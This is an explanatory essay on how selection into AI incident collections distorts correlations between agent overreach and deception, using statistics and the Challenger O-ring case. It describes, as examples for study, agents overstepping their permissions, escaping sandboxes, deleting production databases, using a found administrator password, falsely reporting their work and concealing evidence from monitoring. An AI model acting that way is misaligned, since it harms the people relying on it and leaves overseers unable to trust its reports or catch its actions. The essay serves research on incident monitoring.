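# Selection effects in collections of AI misbehaviour incidents

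## What incident collections are and how events get into them

An AI incident collection is a set of recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted against the wishes of the people it was working for. Volunteers, research groups, security companies and public bodies keep such collections. Several of the newer ones cover only AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files and browse the web with little supervision. A reader might use these collections to investigate whether agents that overstep their permissions also tend to deceive.

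The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) judges overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, and deceptiveness by the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) has overreached. If it then lies to the user about the escape, it has also been deceptive.

Suppose a company runs agents on 10,000 tasks, the agents overstep in 100 of them, and an analyst who reads only those 100 transcripts finds deception in 40. The analyst can't tell from these transcripts whether deception is more common when agents overstep, because that depends on how often agents deceived in the other 9,900 runs. If they deceived in 200 of those, about 2%, deception is strongly associated with overstepping. If they deceived in 3,960, or 40%, there is no association. If they deceived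 in 5,940, or 60%, deception is less common when agents overstep.

This example illustrates most of the terms used later. An incident is one recorded event. The inclusion criterion is the rule an event must satisfy to enter the collection. Here, the criterion is a boundary breach, meaning that the agent acted outside the scope, permissions or environment it was given. The source population is all 10,000 runs, with and without misbehaviour, and a comparison case is a run from that population in which the agent kept within its permissions. Variance is how much a variable differs from case to case. The yes-or-no variable "overstepped" has no variance among the 100 transcripts, because its value is always yes. A correlation measures how closely two variables rise and fall together, so it can be calculated only if both vary. Grading the breaches from mild to severe would restore some variance,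 but the correlation would then measure whether agents that overstep badly deceive more than agents that overstep slightly, which is a different question.

The denominator is the number of runs, uses or users from which the recorded incidents arose. In aviation, dividing fatalities by the miles passengers flew makes it possible to track safety over time. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, fatalities by this measure have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI incident counts rarely come with a denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines people's readiness to notice and report incidents, how much the systems are used, and how often use causes harm. A change in any of these could double the count.

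### The kinds of collection

News-based databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), group press articles by the event they describe. Lists of user posts collect people's accounts of their own dealings with AI systems. For *Scheming in the wild*, for example, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. Expert-scored lists contain fewer events, and experts grade how the agent behaved in each one. The main example is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Security firms keep registers of agent failures for the people who defend against them. Examples include Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) and the register that the software company Oso announced in *Introducing Agents Gone Rogue*.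 Single-incident investigations reconstruct one event in depth. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that OpenAI and researchers from two outside organisations each published an analysis after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These collections do not share a definition of "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025. Its own definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. METR does not require harm, only that the agent acted clearly against the user's intention.

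### Six filters between an event and a collection

To enter a collection, an event must meet the collection's definition of an incident, but somebody must also notice it and several later steps must succeed. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six successive filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

An invented case can go through all six. A bookkeeping firm tells a coding agent to repair a payroll program and restricts the agent to one folder of test files. The agent cannot get its repair to work, finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in to the live payroll server and overwrites records. In its final summary, it claims to have worked only in the test folder.

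Detection requires that the harm occur and that someone be able to perceive it. On Friday, 31 employees receive no wages, and they complain. Attribution requires that people recognise the harm as an AI failure, which happens when an engineer traces the overwritten records to the agent's login. Recording requires that a record exist and survive, and she saves the server log before the system deletes it. Disclosure requires that the record reach someone who reports it. The firm's director lets the engineer publish her account, and a trade journalist writes an article about it. Capture happens when a contributor to the AI Incident Database reads the article and submits it. At the last filter, scope, an editor compares the submission with the database's definition of an incident and accepts it because it describes an alleged harm to people with an AI system behind it.

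Small changes to the story are enough to lose it along the way.

| Filter | A similar event that drops out there |
|---|---|
| Detection | The agent overwrites the records, finishes its test and puts them back. Wages go out on time and nobody looks. |
| Attribution | Wages fail, but the firm blames a contractor who used the same administrator account. |
| Recording | The engineer suspects the agent, but the server keeps its logs for only seven days and nobody saved them. |
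| Disclosure | The firm has the full log, compensates its staff and keeps quiet for fear of losing clients. |
| Capture | A regional newspaper in Slovenia covers the story, and no contributor to the database reads Slovene. |
| Scope | An engineer finds the exposed password before any agent has used it and publishes a warning. |

The event in the last row reaches the database but isn't counted as an incident, because the AI Incident Database treats a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited as an "issue" and keeps issues separately. A collection with a different definition might count it as an incident.

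Mengesha and colleagues list biases along the funnel, including visibility, incentives to disclose, media interest, language, and whether victims can make themselves heard. They rate a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States, or a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates, as very likely to enter a database. Cases of algorithmic bias that people take to court are moderately likely to enter. The least likely is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes, where no claimant has the money to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Some events also get many more chances than others to pass a single filter. The AI Incident Database holds twelve reports on the Hugging Face attack, any one of which could have brought it to a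 contributor's attention, whereas the payroll case depended on one trade article.

The biases multiply, which matters for the opening question because deception affects the filters. An agent that lies well about what it did is harder to catch. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which would weaken recording as well as detection. However, a lie that is discovered probably makes a better story than a plain malfunction and is therefore more likely to be disclosed.

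Invented figures show how these filters could combine. Suppose agents overstep 2,000 times and lie about it in half the cases. If every filter lets through half of what reaches it, about 16 honest breaches and 16 deceptive ones reach the collection. If lying cuts the chance of detection from a half to a quarter, only about 8 deceptive breaches reach it, and deception appears in a third of the entries although the true share is half. If every deceptive breach on record also gets reported, because journalists like them, the number of deceptive entries returns to about 16. The collection then shows the correct share, but only because two large distortions happen to cancel. A reader could not tell from the entries which of these situations produced them.

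None of the incidents on METR's list involve an agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is correct for the listed incidents, but an agent that had erased its traces effectively would have been much less likely to get onto the list, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they do not happen. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

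### Written and unwritten selection

Of the six filters, scope is the one that most collections put in writing. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident by a set of harms that includes violations of human rights and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard" instead. One example of an incident is the OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent wiped the data of a company that rental businesses depend on for software, causing a 30-hour outage. According to an AI-written explanation below the entry, it was admitted because the agent's part was explicit and the harm to the company and its customers had actually happened.

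The stated reason explains only the last step. Other firms may have lost databases to agents, restored them from backups and told nobody. The OECD's rules wouldn't exclude those events, but they would still be missing because nobody outside the firms heard of them. Unwritten selection here means the effect of every filter that no one adopted as a rule.

A written rule can also specify where collectors look. Shaffer Shane and colleagues state openly that they took only posts on X that carried an image or a link to a shared chat, because they wanted evidence of the actual exchange. Their collection also depends on who uses X, who thinks to take a screenshot when an agent misbehaves, and who is willing to post it where an employer might see it, none of which they could write into a rule. They chose X in response to another unwritten filter, the press's choice of what to report. They argue that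 databases that draw on the press favour novel, emotive or deadly events, and so tend to miss technical failures in which nobody dies.

Capture can also distort a collection by turning many incidents into one entry. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor, drawn from news coverage of a different collection, the Loss of Control Observatory, which had counted over 300 incidents in July. A count of entries would give it the same weight as the PocketOS agent's deletion of one database.

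A written criterion can require a trait, so that every entry has it and its variance is zero. Unwritten filters usually make a trait more or less common in the collection than in the source population. Readers can at least see a written criterion, although it may change. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts and rejects reports by a growing set of rules, so entries from different years may have met different tests. To find the unwritten filters, readers have to know how events of that kind come to light, which a few collectors explain. Enkrypt AI tells users of its registry that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

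Compulsory reporting would reduce the selection effect of non-disclosure, but several others would remain. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that even the company running a system may lack the facts, because its logs never covered the relevant activity or have since been destroyed.

### What the collections were built for

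Most of these collections exist so that people can learn from failures. Paeth and colleagues say the AI Incident Database aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur. They modelled it partly on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known software flaw a standard name. Enkrypt AI makes the same comparison, and wants a security team to be able to check during an emergency whether the same thing has happened before. One well-documented case is enough for this purpose. An engineer who reads about the payroll agent can move the administrator's password out of the configuration file without knowing how many other agents left such passwords alone.

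A second purpose of incident collections is to give warning, and speed matters more for this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues object that reports can take days, weeks or months to reach existing databases, while a government facing an out-of-control AI system might need them within hours or minutes. The responses they have in mind range from meeting with the developer to using emergency powers.

Others want accountability. Common Dreams quoted two critics of the Hugging Face inquiries, Arnold and Llerena, who said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

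None of these three uses needs comparison cases, but some other proposed uses need more than a list of incidents. Wei and Heim mention estimating risks for insurance policies, and Enkrypt AI counts insurers among its intended readers. An insurer, however, also has to know how many agents are running without trouble, and the registry doesn't include that number.

A still later use of incident collections is to study which traits occur together. This became possible once people began adding scores and categories to events that had been gathered for another reason. These scores and categories can be a poor fit. Paeth and colleagues report that the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which outside users can apply to their database, classifies failures by technical cause, but the database also includes deepfakes and other deliberate misuse in which the technology worked as designed. METR scored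 its incidents itself, but it based the scores on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop each agent. On its chart of overreach against deception, 25 of the 44 incidents involve both, which a reader could easily mistake for an answer to whether agents that overstep also tend to deceive.

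## What a shared criterion does to a correlation

To learn from METR's 44 incidents whether overreach and deception go together, an analyst would normally calculate a correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1, when one variable falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, through 0 to +1, when both rise together in a perfect straight line. For two variables X and Y,

r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X × s_Y)

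The correlation r is the covariance of X and Y divided by the product of their standard deviations. To get the covariance, we multiply each case's difference from the average of X by its difference from the average of Y, then average these products over all cases. Each standard deviation is the square root of the variance. An inclusion criterion can change all three quantities, so r may be accurate for the collection but badly wrong for the source population.

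### A trait that every entry shares

If a breach scores 1 and no breach scores 0, every case in a collection that includes only breaches scores 1. The average is also 1, so every case's distance from the average is zero. The covariance and s_X are therefore both 0, and the formula becomes 0/0, which has no value. Statistical software usually returns an error or a blank. An analyst who replaces the blank with a zero is reporting no correlation when the correlation is unknown.

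For two yes-or-no variables, the same formula simplifies to the phi coefficient. Call the four possible counts a, b, c and d:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | a | b |
| No breach | c | d |

phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Comparing values of phi shows how much the link depends on runs outside the collection. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs, of which 100 include a breach, and the agent deceived in 30 of those 100. The table gives three possibilities for the other 900.

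| Deceptive runs among the 900 without a breach | phi in all 1,000 runs | Contents of the breach collection |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (5%) | +0.28 | 30 deceptive, 70 honest |
| 270 (30%) | 0 | 30 deceptive, 70 honest |
| 540 (60%) | −0.18 | 30 deceptive, 70 honest |

In the first row, phi is (30 × 855 − 70 × 45) / √(100 × 900 × 75 × 925), or 22,500 / 79,017. The collection is identical in all three rows. It supplies a and b but leaves c and d empty, so the numerator and denominator of phi are both zero when computed from the collection alone. Scoring the 100 transcripts more carefully can't supply c and d.

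When a collection includes only incidents that have both traits, neither trait varies within it, so the usual measures of association between them are undefined. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) treat this as a special case in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*. A list of agents that lied about unauthorised actions would have this problem, since every agent on it both took an unauthorised action and lied about it.

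### A narrower range of severity

Scoring a shared trait by degree restores some of its variance, though usually less than it has in the source population. Suppose every run gets an overreach score, and a collection keeps only the runs with high scores. Let u be the standard deviation of overreach scores in the collection divided by their standard deviation in all runs. If the first is 40% of the second, u is 0.4.

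The effect on the correlation follows in a few steps. Measure overreach (X) and deception (Y) in units of their standard deviations in the source population, so that both variances are 1 there. If deception rises with overreach in a straight line, then Y = rX + e, where e stands for everything else that affects deception and has a variance of 1 − r². Selecting on overreach shrinks the variance of X from 1 to u² but doesn't touch e. In the collection, the covariance is therefore ru² and the variance of Y is r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation in the collection, r′:

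r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives the same formula in slightly different notation. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.4, the correlation in the collection is 0.24 / 0.835, or 0.29. Overreach accounts for 36% of the variance in deception across all runs (the square of 0.6) but only 8% in the collection. The share falls because overreach varies much less in the collection, while the other influences on deception are as strong as before.

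The observed correlation shrinks as the range narrows. A true correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.51 at u = 0.8, 0.41 at u = 0.6 and 0.15 at u = 0.2. As u approaches zero, so does r′, and at exactly zero the calculation again gives 0/0.

The online textbook chapter *Direct Selection* shows the effect in a data set of 668 people who took both of the main US college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores correlate at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is 51% of the original and the correlation is 0.43. The formula predicts 0.41, which is close given that the relationship between real scores isn't perfectly linear. Keeping only people who also scored above 29 on the ACT lowers the correlation to 0.25.

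Selection can also widen the spread. Dropping the middle of the range and keeping both ends gives a u above 1, and the chapter has an example with u = 1.26. At that value, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.69. Comparing the most notorious agent failures with spotless runs, and leaving out the minor lapses, would overstate the correlation in this way.

The formula depends on three conditions, which Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* lists for the version that estimates the population correlation from the sample: the relationship must be linear, the scatter around the line must be the same at every value of X, and selection must depend on X alone. Deception scores probably fail the second condition, because most runs in which an agent behaves well would score zero, whereas scores among serious breaches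 could vary widely.

The third condition rarely holds either. Le and Schmidt (2006) say that selection purely on one of the two variables is rare, and that range restriction almost always comes through some other variable. For press-based collections, that variable might be public interest, which rises with severity but also depends on the company's fame. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, compare the two cases for three variables that all correlate with each other at 0.50. Removing the cases in the lower half on one of the two variables under study reduces their correlation to 0.33, while removing the lower half on the third variable reduces it only to 0.41. This kind of indirect selection is fairly mild, but it becomes far more damaging when both traits under study help determine which cases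 are included.

### Admission for either of two traits

Suppose a collection includes every run in which the agent overstepped or deceived. In the source population of 1,000 runs, overstepping and deception each occur in 10% of runs and are independent, so deception is equally common with and without overstepping.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 10 | 90 |
| No breach | 90 | 810 |

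Here ad and bc are both 8,100, so phi is zero. The rule then excludes the 810 runs with neither trait. This leaves a structural zero, a cell that is empty because the criterion forbids such cases. Among the 190 runs in the collection,

phi = (10 × 0 − 90 × 90) / √(100 × 90 × 100 × 90) = −8,100 / 9,000 = −0.9

Ten per cent of the listed breaches involve deception, compared with 100% of the listed runs without a breach, because a run without a breach was listed only if it involved deception. An analyst who didn't know the rule would conclude that agents that overstep rarely lie.

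*The ABL Rule and the Perils of Post-Selection* (2026), a paper on quantum physics, applies the same proportions to 10,000 people and two medical conditions that each cause the same symptom. Among people with the symptom, 10 in 19 have the first condition and 10 in 19 have the second. If the conditions were independent within this group, about 5 in 19 would have both, but only 1 in 19 does.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946, although *Why entanglement?* (2022) traces the observation back to the economist A. C. Pigou in 1911. It is also called collider bias, because in a diagram of causes the arrows from the two traits collide at the event of being selected. The correlation can appear even when the traits have no causal connection. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) gives the example of tossing two coins repeatedly and keeping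 only the results with at least one head. The remaining results are head–head, head–tail and tail–head, all equally likely, which gives a phi of −0.5 between the coins.

Berkson's paradox doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever the "neither" cell is empty, d = 0 and the formula reduces to

phi = −bc / √[(a + b) × c × (a + c) × b]

When the "neither" cell is empty, phi is either negative or undefined. It is negative if b and c are both above zero. If b is zero, every case is deceptive, and if c is zero, every case is a breach. Either way, one variable is constant, so the covariance is zero and phi is 0/0.

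The same result holds for probabilities. For any two events A and B,

P(A) × P(B) − P(A and B) × P(A or B) = P(A without B) × P(B without A)

The right-hand side is a product of two probabilities, so it is never negative. Dividing by P(B) × P(A or B) shows that P(A given B) is at most P(A given A or B). Once an analyst knows that a case has at least one of the traits, learning that it has B cannot make A more likely.

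The proof holds however the traits are related in the source population, so the correlation in an either-or collection is negative even if the traits are positively correlated in the source. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 runs involve both traits, 50 only a breach, 50 only deception, and 850 neither. Half of the runs with a breach also involve deception, compared with about 6% of the others, and phi is +0.44. Among the 150 runs in the either-or collection, phi is −0.5.

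The formula also simplifies in a way that shows when the distortion is worst:

phi = −√[b/(a + b) × c/(a + c)]

The first fraction is the share of breaches that were honest, and the second is the share of deceptive runs without a breach. For independent traits that each occur in half of all runs, phi is −0.5. At 10% each it is −0.9, and at 1% each it is −0.99. Serious misbehaviour is presumably rare in most ordinary use, so a collection that admits runs with at least one of the two traits would tend to show a nearly perfect negative correlation.

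In practice, collectors admit some cases that fit neither trait and miss many that fit. Nguyen and colleagues derive the general result. Let each p be the chance that a run of a given kind enters the collection. Selection then multiplies the odds ratio (the odds of deception with a breach, divided by the odds of deception without one) by

(p_neither × p_both) / (p_breach only × p_deception only)

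An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If runs with neither trait never enter the collection, selection multiplies the odds ratio by zero, whatever the other runs' chances of entering. If the collection takes every run with either trait plus 5% of the 810 runs with neither, the factor is 0.05 and phi is about −0.59. That is weaker than the −0.9 when no runs with neither trait enter, but it is still a strong negative correlation between unrelated traits.

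The factor can also be exactly 1, so a filter that responds to both traits doesn't always distort the odds ratio. This happens when each trait multiplies the chance of entry by the same amount whether or not the other is present. For example, a breach might double the chance and deception triple it, so that both together multiply it by six. The odds ratio is distorted when the combination multiplies the chance by more or less than the product of the separate effects. If 1% of runs with neither trait enter, 2% of those with only one, and 10% of those with both, perhaps because journalists favour stories about agents that lied about a break-in, the factor is 2.5 and unrelated traits appear positively linked.

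Nguyen and colleagues use figures adapted from Berkson to show that selection can bias a correlation in either direction. In a population of 10 million, 3% of people have gallbladder inflammation, whether or not they have diabetes. With one set of hospital admission rates, 4.9% of hospital patients with diabetes and 3.3% of those without it have gallbladder inflammation, an odds ratio of 1.5. In a second scenario, the hospital sample includes 0.5% of people with neither disease, 5.5% of those with only diabetes, 3.0% of those with only gallbladder inflammation and 10.2% of those with both. The odds ratio is then 0.31. When a collection includes cases with neither trait, an analyst can't predict the direction of the error without some idea of the rate at which each group is included.

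A selection criterion can distort the correlation between two traits without mentioning either one. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* discusses this for studies based on death certificates. Everyone in the data has died, and the diseases whose relationship the researchers want to study can each cause death. An incident database that only includes harmful incidents has a similar problem if overreach and deception can each lead to harm.

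Removing cases from a collection can have a similar effect. If investigators take all the runs with both traits out of the original 1,000 and write them up elsewhere, the cell counts become 0, 90, 90 and 810, and phi is −0.1. The effect is smaller because the removed cell held only 10 runs.

### A cut-off on a total score

A panel of experts might instead choose incidents by their overall seriousness. Suppose the panel scores every run for overreach and deception, adds the two scores and keeps the top 5%. A run that scores low on one can get in only if it scores extremely high on the other, which lowers the correlation between the two scores among the selected runs.

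Let A and B be the two scores, both following the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. Now consider their sum, S = A + B, and their difference, D = A − B. Because A and B have equal variances, S and D are uncorrelated, and algebra gives

correlation of A and B = (var S − var D) / (var S + var D)

In the source population, var S is 2(1 + r) and var D is 2(1 − r), so this expression equals r, as it should. The cut-off applies only to the sum. It shrinks var S to a fraction k of its former size and leaves var D as it was. The correlation in the collection is therefore

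r′ = [k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)]

For the top 5% of a normal distribution, k is 0.138. Independent traits then have a correlation of (0.138 − 1) / (0.138 + 1), or −0.76. A true correlation of +0.5 becomes (0.207 − 0.5) / (0.207 + 0.5), or −0.41.

| True correlation | Top half kept | Top 30% kept | Top 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.76 |
| +0.5 | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.41 |
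| +0.8 | +0.53 | +0.41 | +0.11 |

Sackett and colleagues found nearly the same values for the top half in simulated data, where a true correlation of 0 became −0.47 and one of 0.50 became 0.05. With a 5% cut-off, the true correlation must exceed 0.76 for the collection to show a positive one. A selective collection of "the most serious incidents" could easily make two traits seem to exclude each other when they tend to occur together.

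Other scoring rules distort the correlation less. Sackett and colleagues again started from a true correlation of 0.50 and kept the top half, but changed how the total was calculated. Giving one trait three times the weight of the other left a correlation of 0.13, and ten times the weight left 0.25. Adding a third, unrelated score to an equally weighted total left 0.20. The distortion shrinks further as more traits are added. If the total covers six independent normal scores and the panel keeps the top 5%, each pair correlates at about −0.17.

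Separate cutoffs on two traits also lower the correlation between them less than a cutoff on their total does. When the researchers removed the bottom quarter on one trait and then the bottom third of the remainder on the other, the correlation fell only from 0.50 to 0.35. A very high score on one trait couldn't make up for a low score on the other, so the trade-off that drives the effect was missing.

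A checklist produces the same trade-off. Boot, de Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score*, consider studies that admit people with at least a certain number of symptoms and then analyse how those symptoms relate. They report that positive links shrink and that weak or absent links can turn negative. Suppose three independent traits are each present half the time, and a rule requires at least two. Only four patterns qualify: all three traits, or any two without the third. An entry that lacks one trait must therefore have the other two, which gives each pair of traits a phi of −0.33.

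Selecting on a single score can have the same effect as selecting on a total, because the score combines the true severity of the agent's behaviour with the scorer's error. In a job selection example from Hunter and colleagues, true ability and measurement error correlate at −0.47 among the people selected. In an incident collection with a severity threshold, some of the milder breaches would be included because someone scored them too harshly.

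Boot and colleagues point out that a correlation among the selected cases is still valid as a description of those cases. It becomes misleading when a researcher applies it to a wider population or reads it as evidence that one trait causes or prevents another.

### Selecting on the explanatory variable and on the outcome

When overreach is the explanatory variable and deception the outcome, the regression slope measures how much deception rises, on average, for each extra point of overreach. This is slightly different from what a correlation measures, and some kinds of selection that weaken the correlation leave the slope unchanged.

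Suppose again that the true correlation is 0.6, both variances are 1, and the relationship is linear, so the slope is also 0.6. If a collector chooses runs purely by overreach, the runs chosen at any given level of overreach are a fair sample of all runs at that level. Their average deception matches that of all such runs in the source population, so the slope stays at 0.6.

Suppose the collector keeps only the most deceptive runs. A run with low overreach gets in only if something else made the agent unusually deceptive, while a fairly typical run with high overreach can qualify. Selection therefore raises average deception most among low-overreach runs, which flattens the line relating deception to overreach.

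| Runs in the collection | Correlation | Slope of deception on overreach |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 5% on overreach | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Top 5% on deception | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The correlation is equally wrong in both collections, because the range-restriction formula treats the two variables alike, but the slope depends on which variable was used for selection. The last figure comes from writing overreach as 0.6 times deception plus an unrelated part with a variance of 0.64. Selection cuts the variance of deception to 0.138, so the covariance is 0.6 × 0.138, or 0.083, and the variance of overreach is 0.36 × 0.138 + 0.64, or 0.690. Dividing the covariance by the variance of overreach gives a slope of 0.12.

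Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, work out a more general rule. They describe the chance of selection by

log P(selected) = δ0 + δ1X + δ2Y + δ3XY

where X is the explanatory variable, Y is the outcome and the δs are constants. In a linear regression with normally distributed scatter, selection changes the slope by δ3σ², where σ² is the variance of the outcome around the line. If selection depends on X alone, δ2 and δ3 are zero and the slope stays the same.

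Their result also shows that some kinds of selection on the outcome leave the slope unchanged. If each extra point of deception multiplies the chance of entry by 1.65 at every level of overreach, then δ2 is 0.5 and δ3 is zero. With a scatter variance of 0.64, average deception rises by 0.32 at every level of overreach, so the line moves up but keeps its slope. A cut-off doesn't fit this pattern, since the chance of entry jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

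In principle, a collection that admits events purely by the severity of a breach could give a sound slope of deception on severity, provided severity still varies among the entries. The slope would hold only for the range covered, since a line that fits serious breaches may not extend to runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Deception must also have no effect on entry, which is harder to ensure. Lying affects both detection and disclosure, so even a rule with no deception criterion will probably select on it to some extent.

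### Pooling collections

Pooling small collections makes estimates more precise, but it doesn't undo the effect of a criterion they all share. Ten companies that each publish 100 breaches would supply 1,000 cases. If 300 of these were deceptive, the estimated rate of deception among published breaches would have a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 1.4 percentage points, down from 4.6 with 100 cases. But all 1,000 cases still have the same value for "breach", so that variable has no variance. The pooled table's cells are 300, 700, 0 and 0, and phi is still 0/0. Similarly, if ten collections share a severity cut-off that reduces a correlation from 0.6 to 0.29, pooling them gives a more precise estimate of 0.29.

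Collections with different criteria cause more trouble, because a correlation can be calculated from their pooled data. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, breaches and deception each occur 10% of the time and are independent. Suppose one group lists all 100 breaches and another lists all 100 deceptive runs. Neither list alone gives a correlation, because one trait never varies within it. An analyst who merges the lists and counts the ten shared runs once gets 10 runs with both traits, 90 with only a breach, 90 with only deception and none with neither. A single collector who admitted runs with either trait would get the same table, and its phi is −0.9. If the analyst counts the shared runs twice, the merged data have 20 runs with both traits and phi is −0.82. Both traits vary in the merged data, but the negative correlation comes entirely from the two inclusion rules.

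Merging METR's incidents with the posts gathered by Shaffer Shane and colleagues would carry a similar risk, because the two groups used different criteria.

Pooling can also create a positive association. Suppose two collections each contain 100 incidents, with no association between severe overreach and deception in either. In the first, which a security firm compiled from major attacks, 80% of incidents are severe and 60% are deceptive. In the second, which consists of complaints from ordinary users, the figures are 20% and 10%. The pooled data contain 50 incidents that are both severe and deceptive, 50 that are only severe, 20 that are only deceptive and 80 that are neither, so phi is +0.31. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Taming Entanglement* explains as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into groups. The +0.31 reflects the difference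 between the two sources and does not measure how agents behave within either group.

Averaging correlations from separate collections doesn't avoid the problem. Sackett and colleagues produced six estimates from one simulated population with a true correlation of 0.50, changing only the selection rule, and got 0.42, 0.41, 0.33, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.05. A reader who saw only these figures might think the relationship differed from place to place. Sackett and colleagues then re-examined 62 published correlations between mental ability and interview performance. The average was 0.19 in studies where employers could not have selected people on a combination of the two, and 0.13 in studies where they had, or might have. The studies differed in other ways too, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

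### Factor analysis of selected scores

If experts score each incident on ten or twenty traits, an analyst may use factor analysis to look for a few dimensions that could explain how the scores vary together. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across incidents. Both methods usually start from the correlations between traits, so any distortion in those correlations carries over into their results.

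When two traits have a correlation of +0.5, the combination that varies most is their sum, which accounts for 75% of the total variance. An analyst would probably call it "general severity". After a panel keeps only the 5% of agents with the highest sums, the correlation is −0.41, and the combination that varies most is the difference between the traits, which accounts for 71% of the variance. The agents now seem to fall along a line from "oversteps" to "deceives". The analyst could present this as a discovery about two types of agent, although the panel's cut-off produced it.

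A trait that every entry shares has no correlations, so the analyst must drop it before the analysis. A factor analysis of a breach collection therefore can't include "breach" as a dimension, even though it is the one property all the cases share. A trait with a restricted range stays in the analysis, but its weakened correlations may make it look minor or separate from the other traits.

Foster and Mohler-Kuo (2020), in *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample*, observed such changes in a survey of 5,858 young Swiss men. They classified 356 of the men as depressed from their total scores on a symptom questionnaire, then analysed how those same symptoms correlated. Among the depressed men, the average correlation was 0.29 and the symptoms appeared to form two dimensions. Among all the men, the average was 0.51 and there was one dimension. Both analyses used the same questionnaire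 and method.

The researchers then added randomly chosen non-depressed men to the depressed group in stages. Adding just 36 raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.42, and the second dimension disappeared. The average peaked at 0.65, well above the figure for the whole survey, when the sample held two non-depressed men for every depressed one. Adding some well-behaved runs to an incident collection will therefore not by itself restore the true correlations, because the result also depends on how many the analyst adds.

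## How other fields met the problem

Adding the missing cases has overturned conclusions in several fields. The best-known example is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where the missing cases were already on file. On the evening of 27 January 1986, staff of NASA and of Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, discussed the next morning's forecast of 31°F (about −1°C) by telephone for three hours. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and some engineers feared they would seal too slowly in the cold. NASA launched the shuttle, hot gas leaked through one of the joints, and all seven astronauts died.

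The people on the call had a plot of the seven earlier flights on which O-rings had suffered "thermal distress", which means erosion, excessive heating or gas blowing past the seal. It showed the number of damaged O-rings against the temperature of the joint at launch. The introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989), which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, describes the points as U-shaped. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most damaged O-rings, but the warmest of the seven had two. The group concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights were uninformative.

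The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, put them back in.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with 15% of the warmer ones. Among the seven damaged flights alone, damage doesn't vary, so phi is 0/0. With the 17 undamaged flights included, it is +0.70. If the seven damaged flights had been a random selection from the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because drawing the line between 63°F and 66°F after seeing the data puts it where the contrast is sharpest. However, damage was also more common on cold launches when they were grouped by air temperature,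 which was measured directly, whereas the joint temperatures came from a thermal model. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed the Commission's finding that damage occurred on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder one.

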